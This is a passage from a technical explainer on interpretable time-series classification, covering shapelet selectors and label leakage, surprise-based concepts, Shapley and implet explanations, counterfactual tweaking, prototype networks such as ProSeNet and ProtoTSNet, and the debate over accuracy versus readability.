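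INSHAPE also trains a selector and a predictor together, with an objective of the same form, but its selector receives each segment without the others. An abnormal spike in one segment therefore cannot lead it to select a flat stretch elsewhere as a signal to the predictor.

The restriction also helps with features that only determine which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. A heart scan may best predict the patient's risk if troponin is abnormal, and a chest X-ray may if it is normal. A selector that receives all three results can highlight either the scan or the X-ray and omit the blood test, because its choice already reveals whether troponin was abnormal. A selector that receives only the scan cannot make its decision depend on the blood test.

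But INSHAPE's selector can still encode what a segment contains in its decision to keep or reject it. Suppose normal and abnormal heartbeats differ only in whether the T wave points up or down. The selector can keep the wave only when it points up. The predictor then only has to detect whether that stretch is blank, and the penalty is lower than if the selector always kept the wave. A cardiologist would see the T wave highlighted in the normal beats and nothing highlighted in the abnormal ones.

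The restriction also gets weaker as the segments get longer, because a selector that receives most of a series can classify it by itself. At the highest penalty on cuts tested for INSHAPE, the selected segments covered 82 per cent of the series on average. The selector kept an average of only 0.94 segments, so for some series it kept none and the predictor labelled rows of zeros. Accuracy was still 79 per cent. At the default setting, the selector kept 2.7 segments on average, covering 48 per cent of the series, so the problem is probably smaller there, though these averages cannot rule it out for a particular dataset.

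The INSHAPE paper reports no test for such a code. Its replacement test cannot detect one, because exchanging the segments leaves a code in the mask intact. A predictor trained on random selections of segments, like the one Jethani and colleagues used, could detect such a code.

Jethani and colleagues also build this protection into training. In their method, REAL-X, the predictor learns only from random selections while the selector learns to choose for it. On the digits, REAL-X was right 93.8 per cent of the time with its own predictor and 86.7 per cent with the separate one. Two radiologists compared the regions that four methods highlighted on 50 chest X-rays and ranked REAL-X first almost every time.

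### Concepts from a forecaster's errors

Another way to prevent the leak is to keep the labels out of every step before the final classifier. Abeywickrama, Eldele and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series*, do this with a model called ConceptTime. It begins with a forecaster, a network that learns from unlabelled series to predict each next value. The forecaster returns an expected value μ and a standard deviation σ, which is small when it is confident. The program compares them with the actual value *x*:

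surprise = ½ × (ln σ² + (x − μ)² / σ²)

An error of 1 gives a surprise of 0.8 if σ is 2, but 10.9 if σ is 0.2. Surprise is highest where the forecaster was confident and wrong, which often means the series has started to behave differently. The user sets the number of segments, and the program chooses the boundaries with the largest total surprise, keeping every segment between 8 and 40 steps long.

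The program then describes each segment by the forecaster's average prediction and variance, the segment's length, the pattern of the errors, and how surprise rises and falls within the segment. This makes 15 numbers for a series with one channel. The program clusters these descriptions into 8, 16 or 32 groups, called concepts, without using any labels. Each segment gets a weight for every concept based on how close it is to that concept, and a small network classifies the series from the table of weights.

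Comparison with earlier cases is therefore built in, because the classifier receives only closeness to concepts, and a display can show the training segments nearest to each concept. However, two identical calm stretches can belong to different concepts if one follows a calm stretch and the other follows a spike, because the forecaster predicted only one of them. Two stretches that look different can also share a concept, so a match between segments that don't look alike is not necessarily an error.

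Abeywickrama and colleagues conclude that departures from the forecast, not the shape of the signal, separate the classes. Their main evidence comes from smartphone recordings of human activity, where the forecaster's average predictions and variances gave 87.7 per cent accuracy and statistics of the raw signal's shape gave 42.7 per cent. But an average one-step prediction usually lies close to the segment's actual average, so the first set of features may mainly reflect how high each sensor read. Adding the pattern of errors and the surprise to that set lowered accuracy to 85.7 per cent, which also suggests that the errors were not decisive on this dataset.

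No labels are used before the final network, so no selector can learn to pass them on. However, the researchers chose the number of segments and the kinds of description by validation accuracy, which gives the labels a small indirect influence. They also note that people have to work out what each concept means after training.

ConceptTime also keeps the distance from each segment to its nearest concept, so it can warn when no known case is close. The researchers tested the warning by adding noise to the activity recordings and comparing noisy recordings with clean ones. The noisy recording got the worse score in 86 per cent of pairs with weak noise and 99 per cent of pairs with strong noise. The classifier's confidence separated noisy from clean recordings hardly better than chance.

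### Shapelets for a finished classifier

The methods so far require training a new classifier, but shapelets can also help explain a black-box classifier that is already in use. *ShapeX* first learns a set of shapelets, training them to separate the classes, match real segments closely and differ from one another. It then marks the stretches of a new series that strongly match each shapelet and measures how much each stretch affects the black box's output.

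ShapeX measures each segment's contribution with the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. It removes segments in different combinations and averages the change that each one makes. Suppose the black box gives "infarction" a probability of 0.50 with neither segment A nor segment B present, 0.80 with A alone, 0.60 with B alone and 0.95 with both. Adding A raises the probability by 0.30 if B is absent and by 0.35 if B is present, so A's Shapley value is 0.325. B's is 0.125, and the two add up to the whole rise of 0.45. The number of combinations grows rapidly as segments are added, so ShapeX considers only combinations of connected segments, which makes the result an approximation.

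To remove a segment, ShapeX replaces it with a straight line between its two ends. Replacing it with zeros would create sudden jumps that the black box might react to. But a segment that is already straight hardly changes. If a segment covers exactly the raised, level part of an ECG that signals a heart attack, the line that replaces it is just as high, so the segment gets a low score even if the black box relies on it.

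ShapeX learns its shapelets from the true labels rather than from the black box's output. The Shapley values describe the black box, but only for the stretches that the shapelets pick out. If the classifier relies on an artefact at the edge of the recording that matches no shapelet, the artefact will not appear in the explanation.

Meng, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *Implet*, raise this concern about any shapelets that researchers fit to explain a black box, because the shapelets may describe the data and not the model. They start from the model. An existing method, such as one that uses the model's gradients, gives every time step an importance score. Their program then looks for unbroken stretches with high scores, which they call implets. A stretch from step *l* to step *r* qualifies if

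(|wₗ| + … + |wᵣ|) + λ(r − l + 1) ≥ φ

where *w* is the importance of a step, λ = 0.1 and φ = 1. The formula cannot be quite what the program uses. Every added step increases the total, so the search for the best end point would always choose the longest stretch allowed, which is half the series. Yet the researchers report implets of about 3 steps in series of 24.

The program groups the implets with a form of DTW that compares both the values and their importance. Two identical dips therefore go into separate groups if the model relied on only one of them. On Gun/NoGun, the program found two groups in each class, one for the rising arm and one for the falling arm, much like the shapelets that Lines and colleagues found.

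Meng and colleagues tested implets on 13 datasets with two neural networks. They replaced each implet with a smooth random curve, and did the same to random segments of equal length. Replacing implets almost always lowered accuracy more than replacing random segments. Replacing shapelets from the shapelet transform often lowered accuracy no more than replacing random segments, which supports their concern, although those shapelets were also long. The method did poorly on two datasets. In one, vibrations repeat throughout the recording, and in the other, recognising the class requires several events, so replacing a single segment left enough evidence elsewhere.

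To check that the groups apply to new series, they searched other recordings for segments that resembled a group's average in value alone. Removing those segments did nearly as much damage as removing implets. A group's average therefore gives readers a case to compare with and represents something the model uses. But all of this depends on the importance scores, and the implets were worse with LIME, whose scores tend to be sparse and scattered.

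### Changing a series until the label flips

Shapelets can also show what would have to change for a series to get a different label. *Explainable time series tweaking via irreversible and reversible temporal transformations* (Karlsson, Rebane and colleagues, 2018) does this for the random shapelet forest, a classifier in which many shapelet trees vote. The forest is hard to read because it combines so many trees, though each tree is easy to read by itself.

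Their program takes a path that leads to the desired label in one of the trees and alters the series until it passes every test on that path. If a test requires a shapelet to be present, the program moves a segment closer to it, and if the test requires it to be absent, the program moves the matching segments away. The whole forest then classifies the altered series. Among the altered series that get the desired label, the program returns the one closest to the original.

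Suppose a test requires a distance of at most 0.8 to the shapelet (0, 2, 0). The series (1, 0, 2, 1, 0) has a matching distance of 1 and fails. Lowering its fourth value from 1 to 0.8 brings the distance to exactly 0.8, and the series passes. This shows the reader how far the series was from passing and which value made it fail.

With many tests, a change that satisfies one can undo a change made for another. Karlsson and colleagues prove that finding the smallest change is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. They offer two approximate methods. One locks every segment it changes, so the distance from the original can only grow, and the program can drop an attempt as soon as that distance exceeds the smallest found so far. The other allows later changes to overwrite earlier ones.

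In their Gun/NoGun example, changing two short stretches of a pointing movement makes the forest label it as drawing a gun. They also suggest that people could use such changes to move a case from "sick" to "healthy". That suggestion goes too far for an ECG, because the program changes the recording and not the heart, and the altered trace may be one that no heart could produce.

*Shapelet-Based Counterfactual Explanations for Multivariate Time Series* (2022) extends the approach to any classifier. The method collects shapelets that occur in only one class and records where in the series they usually appear. To turn a series of class A into class B, it replaces the shapelets typical of A with the values of a neighbouring series at the same steps, then inserts shapelets typical of B at their usual places. It changes one channel at a time and stops when the classifier's label changes. If no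 single channel is enough, it combines channels.

The survey *What-If Explanations Over Time* (2026) lists the method of Karlsson and colleagues beside newer ones that evolve altered series over many generations or copy a stretch from the most similar series of another class. Copying helps readers compare cases because the new stretch comes from a real recording, which can be shown in full, although the joined series is still artificial.

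## Prototypes inside a neural network

A display can plot a stretch copied from a known sequence over the input because both consist of recorded values. A neural network that compares embeddings instead uses prototypes that are lists of numbers, perhaps 40 each, with no units or time axis, so they cannot be plotted this way. Its designers have to keep each prototype close to something a person would recognise, and they need a way to show what it represents.

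### Learning prototypes along with the classifier

Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, did both for images. Their encoder turns a picture of a handwritten digit, 784 pixels in all, into 40 numbers between 0 and 1. The network also holds 15 prototypes of 40 numbers each, which start out random. To label a picture, the program computes the squared distance from its embedding to every prototype. For each digit, it multiplies the 15 distances by that digit's weights and adds up the products. The softmax function then turns the ten totals into probabilities that add up to 1:

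probability of class k = e^(total of class k) / (sum of e^(total) over all classes)

Gradient descent adjusts the encoder, the prototypes and the weights together, so the network learns which pictures count as close. A person decides this in advance when using Euclidean distance or DTW.

To display a prototype, the program uses a decoder, a second network that turns 40 numbers back into a picture. The decoder learns by reconstructing the training pictures from their embeddings. It can then draw a picture from any list of 40 numbers, including a prototype.

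The classification loss alone would let prototypes drift away from real cases, as learned shapelets do, so Li and colleagues add two terms. The first is the average squared distance from each prototype to the nearest training embedding, and the second is the average squared distance from each training embedding to the nearest prototype.

A small example shows why the network needs both terms. Suppose an embedding is a single number and three training cases lie at 0, 0.2 and 5. Prototypes at 0 and 0.2 coincide with real cases, so the first term is 0, but the case at 5 has no prototype near it, so the second term is 4.8² / 3 = 7.68. Adding prototypes at 5 and 9 gives every case a matching prototype, so the second term falls to 0. But the prototype at 9 is 4 away from the nearest case, so the first term rises to 4² / 4 = 4.

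Li and colleagues confirmed this on pictures of cars seen from 11 angles. Without the first term, the decoded prototypes did not look like cars. Without the second, some prototypes looked alike and the set did not cover all the angles.

As in the shapelet transform, the weights multiply distances, so a close match to a prototype with a negative weight subtracts little from the class's score. A prototype that looks like a 6, for example, has a weight of about −11 for the digit 6. One of the 15 prototypes looks like a 2, but its weights for 7 (−4.82) and 8 (−4.14) are more negative than its weight for 2 (−2.69), so a person who saw only the picture would misjudge its role. A scribble far from every prototype produces large totals that differ widely, and softmax can turn them into a confident label.

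### Heartbeats and breathing as pictures

Gee, Garcia-Olano and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Deep Classification of Time-Series Data with Learned Prototypes*, applied this network to recordings of premature babies, who often have a slowed heart rate and stop breathing for some seconds. They drew 15-second ECG clips as images, the way a clinician sees them, and sorted them by heart rate as normal, mildly slow, or moderately to severely slow.

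The classes overlap, since a rate of 81 beats per minute counts as mild and 79 as moderate. Gee and colleagues found that in such data the prototypes move to the extreme cases at the edge of the embeddings and leave the disputed middle uncovered. They added a penalty that pushes prototypes apart:

penalty = 1 / (ln A + ε)

Here *A* is the average squared distance from a prototype to the nearest other prototype, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The penalty is 0.43 for *A* = 10 and 0.22 for *A* = 100, so spreading the prototypes out lowers the penalty, but by less and less as *A* grows. The formula works only when *A* is above 1. At *A* = 0.9 the logarithm is negative and the penalty is about −9.5, which rewards prototypes for staying close together.

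To measure the penalty's effect, Gee and colleagues found the training recording nearest to each prototype. Their score is 1 if every prototype has a different nearest recording, and about 0.94 if two out of ten share one. With ten prototypes for the ECG clips, the penalty raised the score from 0.83 to 0.90. For the breathing recordings, the score was 0.96 without the penalty and between 0.94 and 1.00 with it, so there was little room for improvement. Too strong a penalty made the prototypes cluster again.

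Two of the ECG prototypes showed different patterns within the moderate or severe class, a distinction missing from the labels. In one, the gaps between heartbeats lengthened progressively, and in the other, one long gap came suddenly. A clinician might well want to treat these differently.

The decoder was the main weakness. It produced nearly perfect pictures when there were few prototypes, but the classifier was then less accurate. Adding many more prototypes raised accuracy and made the pictures noisy. Gee and colleagues suggested replacing the image encoder with a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time.

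### ProSeNet

The model of Ming and Qu, called ProSeNet, has such an encoder and no decoder. A recurrent network keeps a list of numbers, its state, and updates it at every step:

hₜ = g(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ is the item at step *t* (for example, a word), hₜ₋₁ is the state before that item, and *g* is a function that the network learns. The state after the last item is the embedding of the whole sequence.

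ProSeNet turns the distance *d* between an embedding and a prototype into a similarity score:

similarity = e^(−d²)

The score is 1 if the two are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. For each class, the program multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the products. It then applies softmax to the totals.

In one example from the paper, a customer praises a restaurant's pizza but complains that the service is extremely slow. Two prototypes contribute nearly everything to the label:

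| Prototype | Similarity | Weight for "negative" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good food, worst service | 0.69 | 2.1 | 1.45 |
| Service is really slow | 0.30 | 1.1 | 0.33 |
| Total | | | 1.78 |

If the total for "positive" were 0, softmax would give "negative" a probability of 0.86. The reader can check this sum by hand and see that the first prototype accounts for four fifths of it.

The weights cannot be negative, so a prototype can add points to a class but never take any away. This avoids explanations such as "it is negative because it does not resemble that positive review". If a review resembles none of the prototypes, all its similarity scores are near 0, so both class totals are near 0 and each class gets a probability close to one half.

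A score of 0.69 means that the squared distance between two embeddings is 0.37, not that the reviews share 69 per cent of their words. The encoder determined that distance. The section after next covers cases in which the score and human judgement disagree.

### What each part of the loss prevents

ProSeNet's loss has five parts. Two of them are the terms of Li and colleagues, which Ming and Qu call evidence and clustering.

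| Term | It grows when | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Classification loss | The probability of the true class is low | The labels are wrong |
| Clustering | A training sequence is far from its nearest prototype | Some inputs have no similar case to show |
| Evidence | A prototype is far from every training sequence | The prototype stands for nothing real |
| Diversity | Two prototypes are closer than a set distance | Several prototypes show the same thing |
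| Sparsity | The weights are large | An explanation lists many small contributions |

The diversity term adds up the following over all pairs of prototypes:

max(0, d_min − distance between the two)²

With d_min = 2, a pair of prototypes at distance 0.5 gets a penalty of 2.25, a pair at 1.5 gets 0.25, and a pair at 3 gets none. Unlike the penalty of Gee and colleagues, this one is zero once the prototypes are far enough apart, and it never changes sign.

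The user sets the strength of each term, and the terms work against each other. A strong diversity term can push a prototype away from a common kind of sequence because another prototype is already nearby, while the clustering term pulls the prototype back.

### Projection and shortening

The evidence term brings prototypes near the embeddings of real sequences, but a prototype can be displayed as a real sequence only if it matches one exactly. Every few epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data), ProSeNet therefore replaces each prototype with the embedding of the nearest training sequence, a step called projection. Each prototype is then the embedding of a particular review, so the program can print that review.

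Training then continues, and each update of the encoder changes the embeddings of all sequences, so the prototype and the review's embedding move apart until the next projection. The final match is exact only if the program projects the prototypes after its last change to the encoder.

A real sequence usually contains items that have nothing to do with its class. A vehicle's log may list 20 faults, of which two announce a breakdown. ProSeNet can shorten such a prototype by looking for a sequence with fewer items whose embedding still lies close to the prototype. A log of 20 faults has about a million shortened versions, too many to try for every log, so the program uses beam search:

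1. Start with the few sequences closest to the prototype.
2. Remove one item from each of them, in every possible way.
3. Keep the few best results, and repeat the removal with those.

If the program keeps three candidates per round, it needs at most 627 trials for a log of 20 faults. Suppose a prototype lists faults in the battery, the wipers, the alternator and the radio. Removing the wiper and radio faults hardly moves the embedding, while removing the alternator fault moves it far away. The search ends with the battery and alternator faults, a pair that a mechanic can recognise quickly.

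### Events, text, proteins and signals

Ming and Qu use the same procedure for fault logs, reviews, proteins and heartbeats. Only the items differ:

| Sequence | One item | A prototype | What the reader compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle log | A fault code | Battery fault, then alternator fault | Which faults came, and in what order |
| Review | A word | "Service is really slow" | Meaning |
| Protein | A letter for one of 20 amino acids | A protein of known family | Shared runs of letters |
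| Heartbeat | A voltage | A beat with an early, wide main spike | The shape of the trace |

For proteins, the prototype might be the alpha chain of human haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. It begins MVLSPADKTNVKAAWGKV. The beta chain, a member of the same family, begins MVHLTPEEKSAVTALWGKV. With the H in the beta chain skipped, 11 of the first 18 letters match, including the run WGKV. A biologist can judge from this whether the resemblance is reasonable. For a heartbeat, the prototype might be an early beat with a wide main spike, a sign that the beat began in the lower chambers of the heart. A cardiologist can overlay it on the new beat, as with the nearest neighbour.

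Prototypes vary in how easy they are to interpret more than the table suggests. In an eight-word review, any reader can see that the two texts share a complaint about service. This is harder with the alpha chain, which has 142 letters. The recurrent encoder compresses the whole sequence into one list of numbers, so displaying both proteins in full doesn't show which letters made their encodings similar.

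### Letting experts edit the prototypes

Because the prototypes are sequences that people can read, people can also change them. ProSeNet lets an expert make three kinds of edit:

- delete a prototype that is irrelevant or repeats another;
- revise one, for example by cutting a review down to the words that matter;
- add one, such as a rare fault pattern that a mechanic knows but the network has missed.

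The program then continues training the network with the edited sequences fixed. After each encoder update, it recomputes their embeddings, so each prototype remains the embedding of the sequence the expert chose. In ordinary training, projection may replace a prototype's sequence with another.

*ProtoSteer* (Ming, Xu and colleagues, 2019) is an interactive tool that lets experts inspect and edit prototypes without going through the model's developers. This could help when a model learns an irrelevant prototype. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of models with prototypical parts, describes an image classifier for skin lesions that learned a prototype for coloured patches that appeared only in photographs of benign lesions. A dermatologist would see at once that the patches are unrelated to the condition of the skin.

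Deleting such a prototype may not fix the problem, because the encoder still responds to coloured patches and another prototype can take its place. Elhadri and colleagues describe an extra loss term that keeps the network from relearning the rejected prototype. They also warn that editing prototypes can lower accuracy if the features that work do not match human intuition, and that a careless or hostile editor can corrupt the model.

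### "This looks like that"

Prototypical parts let a display mark the stretch of a sequence that matched. They come from image recognition, where *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced a network called ProtoPNet. Its encoder turns a photograph of a bird into a grid of 7 × 7 embeddings, one for each region, and each prototype stands for a region of a training photograph. The network compares a prototype with all 49 regions and keeps the highest similarity score. For a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head scored 6.499 against the head of a known bird of that species, and the wing scored 4.392 against a known wing. A weighted sum of such scores gives the total for each species. The explanation has the form "this part of the bird looks like that part of a known one" and shows which regions the network compared.

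Most later work has continued to focus on images. Of the 53 papers in the survey by Elhadri and colleagues, 42 concern images and four concern sequences. *Prototype-Guided Classification Sub-Task Decoupling Framework* (2026) still describes prototype learning as relatively underexplored for time series.

### ProtoTSNet

*ProtoTSNet* (Małkus, Bobek and Nalepa, 2025) adapts ProtoPNet to multivariate time series. It makes sense to process a photograph's colour channels together, but some channels of a recording may be pure noise, and an encoder that mixes all the channels from the start spreads that noise through all its features.

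ProtoTSNet therefore splits its encoder into 32 groups. Each group receives a random selection of the channels, with zeros in place of the others. If there are 10 channels and the user sets the share to 0.5, each group gets five. The paper describes rounding this number down. With three channels and a share of 0.25, a setting the researchers used, that would leave each group with no channels, so the program presumably keeps at least one.

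Each group turns its channels into a single new series of the original length. A final layer mixes the 32 series into 32 others, one time step at a time. These form the embedding, which, unlike ProSeNet's, still has a time axis. A prototype has the same form, with 32 series of *L* steps each.

To compare the two, the program slides the prototype along the embedding, much as a shapelet slides along a series, and keeps the best match:

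similarity = the maximum over all segments of ln((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

Here *d* is the distance between the prototype and the segment, and ε is a small constant that keeps the score finite. The following table sets this score beside ProSeNet's, with ε = 0.0001:

| d² | ProSeNet: e^(−d²) | ProtoTSNet: ln((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 9.21 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 4.61 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 2.40 |
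| 1 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 |

ProSeNet's score barely distinguishes an exact match from a close one, while the logarithmic score drops by half between *d*² = 0 and *d*² = 0.01, so a nearly perfect match can outweigh several good ones. The logarithmic score's maximum also depends on ε, so a reader who sees 2.40 needs to know that the maximum was 9.21 to interpret it.

Like the matching distance, the maximum discards the position of the match and the number of matches.

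### Training in stages

Each class has its own prototypes, 10 in most experiments. The loss includes a cluster term, which penalizes a training series if none of its segments is close to a prototype of its own class, and a separation term, which penalizes it if any segment is close to a prototype of another class. Without the separation term, a prototype could capture a movement common to all classes, and a match with it, though accurate, would not help identify the class.

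The paper writes the separation term with a minus sign and also gives it a negative weight, −0.008. The two signs cancel, which would reward closeness to the wrong classes, so one of them must be a mistake.

Training begins without prototypes. For 50 epochs, the encoder learns with a decoder to reconstruct the series, and the program then throws the decoder away. For another 50 epochs, it trains only the prototypes and the mixing layer, so that the randomly chosen prototypes can settle among the embeddings. Four cycles follow, each with three stages:

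1. Train the encoder, the mixing layer and the prototypes together.
2. Project each prototype onto the closest segment in the training data.
3. Adjust only the weights that connect the prototypes to the classes.

The encoder does not change after the last projection, so every prototype in the finished model is exactly the embedding of a real segment.

The weights start at 1 for a prototype's own class and −0.5 for every other class. ProtoTSNet allows negative weights but penalises them in the third stage, whereas ProSeNet forbids them. A strong penalty removes nearly all of the negative weights, so the explanations consist almost entirely of resemblances, but it also reduces accuracy to some extent.

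### From the embedding back to the signal

Showing the prototype to a person takes one more step, because a segment of the embedding is not a segment of the recording. Each step of the embedding depends on several steps of the input, and that stretch is its receptive field. In a network whose layers each combine three neighbouring steps, the receptive field is 3 steps after one layer, 5 after two and 7 after three. If *R* is the receptive field, a prototype of *L* steps depends on

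L + R − 1

steps of the recording. With *L* = 22 and *R* = 7, that makes 28. A display that marked only 22 would omit six steps that could have affected the match.

The receptive field limits how precise such an explanation can be. In a deep network it may cover the whole recording, and then even the shortest prototype depends on all of it. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) makes this point about images and proposes a "Goldilocks" zone, in which the receptive field is small enough to pick out a recognisable part and large enough for good accuracy. ProtoPNet enlarges its 7 × 7 map of scores to the size of the photograph and frames the highest values, but the score can depend on a larger region than the one framed.

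The length of the prototypes matters just as much, and Małkus and colleagues chose it by cross-validation for each of the 30 UEA datasets. For ten of them, this was the full length of the series, so the explanation was no more specific than one from a nearest-neighbour classifier. For MotorImagery, a set of brain recordings, the chosen length was 1 per cent of the series, or 30 of 3,000 steps.

### Which channels mattered

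A prototypical part in ProtoTSNet spans all the channels, so its picture cannot show which of them mattered. The program estimates each channel's importance from the mixing layer. For each of the 32 mixed series, it adds up the weights of all the groups that received the channel and takes the absolute value of the total. The channel's importance is the sum of these 32 absolute values.

A small example has two groups and two mixed series. Group 1 receives channels A and B, and group 2 receives only B. The first mixed series weights group 1 by 0.8 and group 2 by −0.6, and the second weights them by 0.1 and 0.5. The importance of A is 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9, and the importance of B is |0.8 − 0.6| + |0.1 + 0.5| = 0.8.

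B ranks lower although it reaches the embedding by more routes, because 0.8 and −0.6 partly cancel. They may not cancel in the embedding, since the two groups can produce quite different series. The formula also treats every channel a group receives as fully used, so A would still score 0.9 even if group 1 had learned to ignore it. Małkus and colleagues add that the score describes the whole model rather than a single prototype, and that it tends to be too high when each group receives many channels.

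The score worked in a test with a known answer. The researchers made artificial series with three channels, only two of which carried information about the class, and only in the first 40 of 100 steps. The score was clearly lower for the uninformative channel. The prototypes, each 20 steps long, all overlapped the informative stretch, but some also included uninformative steps. A partial overlap was enough to separate the classes, so the loss did not push those prototypes further into the informative stretch.

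### Hand signs

Libras is a dataset of 15 types of hand movement from Brazilian sign language. Each recording follows the hand's two coordinates for 45 steps. Małkus and colleagues cut the prototypes to two per class so they could look at them more closely. They drew each prototype as a path across the page with the prototypical part in blue, next to the four test recordings whose segments matched it best. One prototype is a single arch, and the matching segments are arches too. Another is a short zigzag in which the hand reverses direction. These drawings are much easier to read than two curves over time, but they are possible only because the two channels are positions in a plane.

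The two prototypes of a class sometimes covered the same fragment of the same recording, sometimes different fragments of it, and sometimes two distinct ways of making the movement. An expert can learn something from seeing two ways of making the movement. Prototypes that cover the same fragment are duplicates, which ProSeNet's diversity term would penalise.

The researchers also counted how often the prototype with the highest similarity score belonged to the recording's true class. The median across classes was 90 per cent, but the figure for class 2 was 8 per cent. When the best match comes from another class, the predicted label can still be right, because it depends on the weighted sum over all 30 prototypes. However, a display that showed only the best match would present a movement from another class as the reason for the label. These mismatches occur partly because some prototypes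 had positive weights for several classes.

With the usual ten prototypes per class, Libras has 150 prototypes for 180 training recordings, and Handwriting, with 26 classes, has 260 prototypes for 150 recordings. Prototypes are supposed to reduce the number of cases a person has to look through, but here they hardly do. Elhadri and colleagues call the right number an open question, since a small set is easier to read but a larger one gives the network more to compare a recording with.

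### Three ways to make a vector visible

A decoder, projection and shortening each answer the question of what a learned list of numbers looks like.

| Method | What the reader sees | Relation to the prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder | An artificial picture | As close as the decoder is accurate |
| Projection | A real case or segment | Exact, because the program moves the prototype to fit |
| Shortening | A real case with items removed | Exact, because the program embeds the shortened sequence |

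Chen and colleagues gave up the decoder because it failed to produce realistic pictures from natural photographs. But a decoder can reveal what the embedding has left out, which projection cannot do. In the car experiment of Li and colleagues, all the decoded prototypes had the same average colour, because colour does not indicate the car's angle and the decoder could draw only what the embedding had kept. Projection would have shown a particular car, perhaps a red one, and the reader could not have known that the red was irrelevant. An average colour can also come from a blurry decoder, so this interpretation is safe only if the decoder reconstructs other pictures well.

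Projection buys its exactness by changing the model. Moving a prototype changes every similarity score that depends on it and can change labels. Chen and colleagues prove a guarantee against this. If projection moves the prototypes only a little, a correct label stays the same provided that its total leads the next by at least

2 × m × ln((1 + δ)(2 − δ))

where *m* is the number of prototypes per class and δ, between 0 and 1, describes how far they may move. They summarise the condition as "some confidence". But the logarithm never falls below ln 2, however small δ is. With ten prototypes per class, the lead must be at least 13.9, which corresponds to odds of about a million to one. Projection may well be harmless for less certain cases, but the theorem does not cover them. Comparing the labels before and after projection answers the question directly for any given dataset.

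Removing items from a prototype to shorten it works well when each item means something on its own, as fault codes do. Removing words from a review soon breaks its grammar, and removing steps from a heartbeat joins moments that were far apart, creating a jump that no heart produced. For signals, a prototypical part shortens the example by keeping one unbroken stretch.

With all three methods, the reader still has to work out which property of the case matters. If the case is an arch in a hand movement, the network may be matching its height, speed or direction. Elhadri and colleagues report that some image models show several examples for each prototype, which helps because the examples differ in whatever the network ignores. The four matching recordings beside each Libras prototype can help in the same way. If they differ in size but all bend the same way, the network probably did not match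 them by size.

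## What readability costs in accuracy

Projection, shortening and the ban on negative evidence make a prototype model easier to read, but each also restricts it. Researchers disagree about how much such restrictions reduce accuracy.

Some researchers expect readable models to be less accurate. Wen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Shedding Light on Time Series Classification Using Interpretability Gated Networks*, argue that features people can understand have limited flexibility, so deep networks can outperform models that rely on them. Małkus and colleagues likewise call it natural for unrestricted models to be more accurate. Every restriction excludes some possible models, and the best one may be among them. For instance, a classifier that uses only matching distances cannot take the order of two spikes into account.

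Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Because data are finite, many different models may fit them almost equally well. Rudin calls these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large, it probably includes a readable model, so requiring readability would sacrifice little accuracy. One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. It uses more than 130 factors, but three machine-learned rules about age, sex and earlier offences are about as accurate.

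Readable results can also help people improve the data. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. The team made significant gains by interpreting the results, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from.

Rudin's argument is strongest for data with naturally meaningful features, such as a person's age. The 48th voltage reading in a heartbeat means little by itself, so a classifier has to construct its own features. Images pose the same problem, and Rudin, who helped develop prototype networks for images, claims only that they have so far been about as accurate as the networks they were adapted from. The Rashomon argument also doesn't guarantee that training will find the readable model, and Rudin concedes that restrictions on the model usually make the search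 harder.

Rudin also warns that anyone can create an artificial trade-off by removing parts of a complex model until it gets worse. A readable method has to be compared with the best alternatives to find out how much accuracy is lost by choosing it, because comparing two settings of one model shows only the accuracy lost by simplifying that model.

### Shapelet methods and their rivals

In a 2017 comparison of 18 classifiers on 85 UCR datasets, only nine were significantly more accurate than two simple benchmarks, one of them nearest neighbour with DTW. In 2023, Middlehurst and colleagues reviewed newer methods on 112 UCR datasets, each divided into training and test data in 30 different ways, and on 30 new datasets. Two classifiers were significantly better than all the others: MultiROCKET+Hydra, which slides thousands of random patterns along a series, and HIVE-COTE 2, which combines the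 votes of several kinds of classifier.

Any classifier that used only shapelets therefore ranked below these two in 2023. Shapelets contributed to the top result, because one of the classifiers whose votes HIVE-COTE combines uses a shapelet transform. But nobody could read the combined vote as a comparison with a few known cases.

In 2026, *INSHAPE* compared its method with six others that use shapelets. The table gives each method's average rank over all datasets, where rank 1 on a dataset is the most accurate method.

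| Method | How it uses shapelets | UCR accuracy | UCR rank | UEA accuracy | UEA rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTS | Learns their values | 62.6% | 5.80 | 71.5% | 3.18 |
| ShapeNet | Chooses segments by their embeddings | 72.1% | 4.37 | 63.1% | 4.95 |
| SVP-T | Passes segments to a neural network | 70.2% | 4.28 | 67.8% | 3.70 |
| ShapeConv | Learns them as a network's filters | 74.8% | 4.12 | 66.6% | 4.05 |
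| SBM | Learns them and scores their presence | 73.8% | 3.94 | 72.8% | 2.57 |
| SoftShape, reduced | Uses only the top-scoring segments | 78.2% | 3.11 | not tested | not tested |
| INSHAPE | Selects segments for each input | 84.1% | 2.40 | 74.3% | 2.55 |

INSHAPE led clearly on the univariate datasets. On the multivariate ones it was barely ahead of SBM, which was more accurate on 14 of the 30. INSHAPE was also at least as accurate as two models that use the whole series and are harder to interpret. On the UCR datasets it reached 84.05 per cent, compared with 84.00 for the full SoftShape and 79.88 for the full model that contains SBM.

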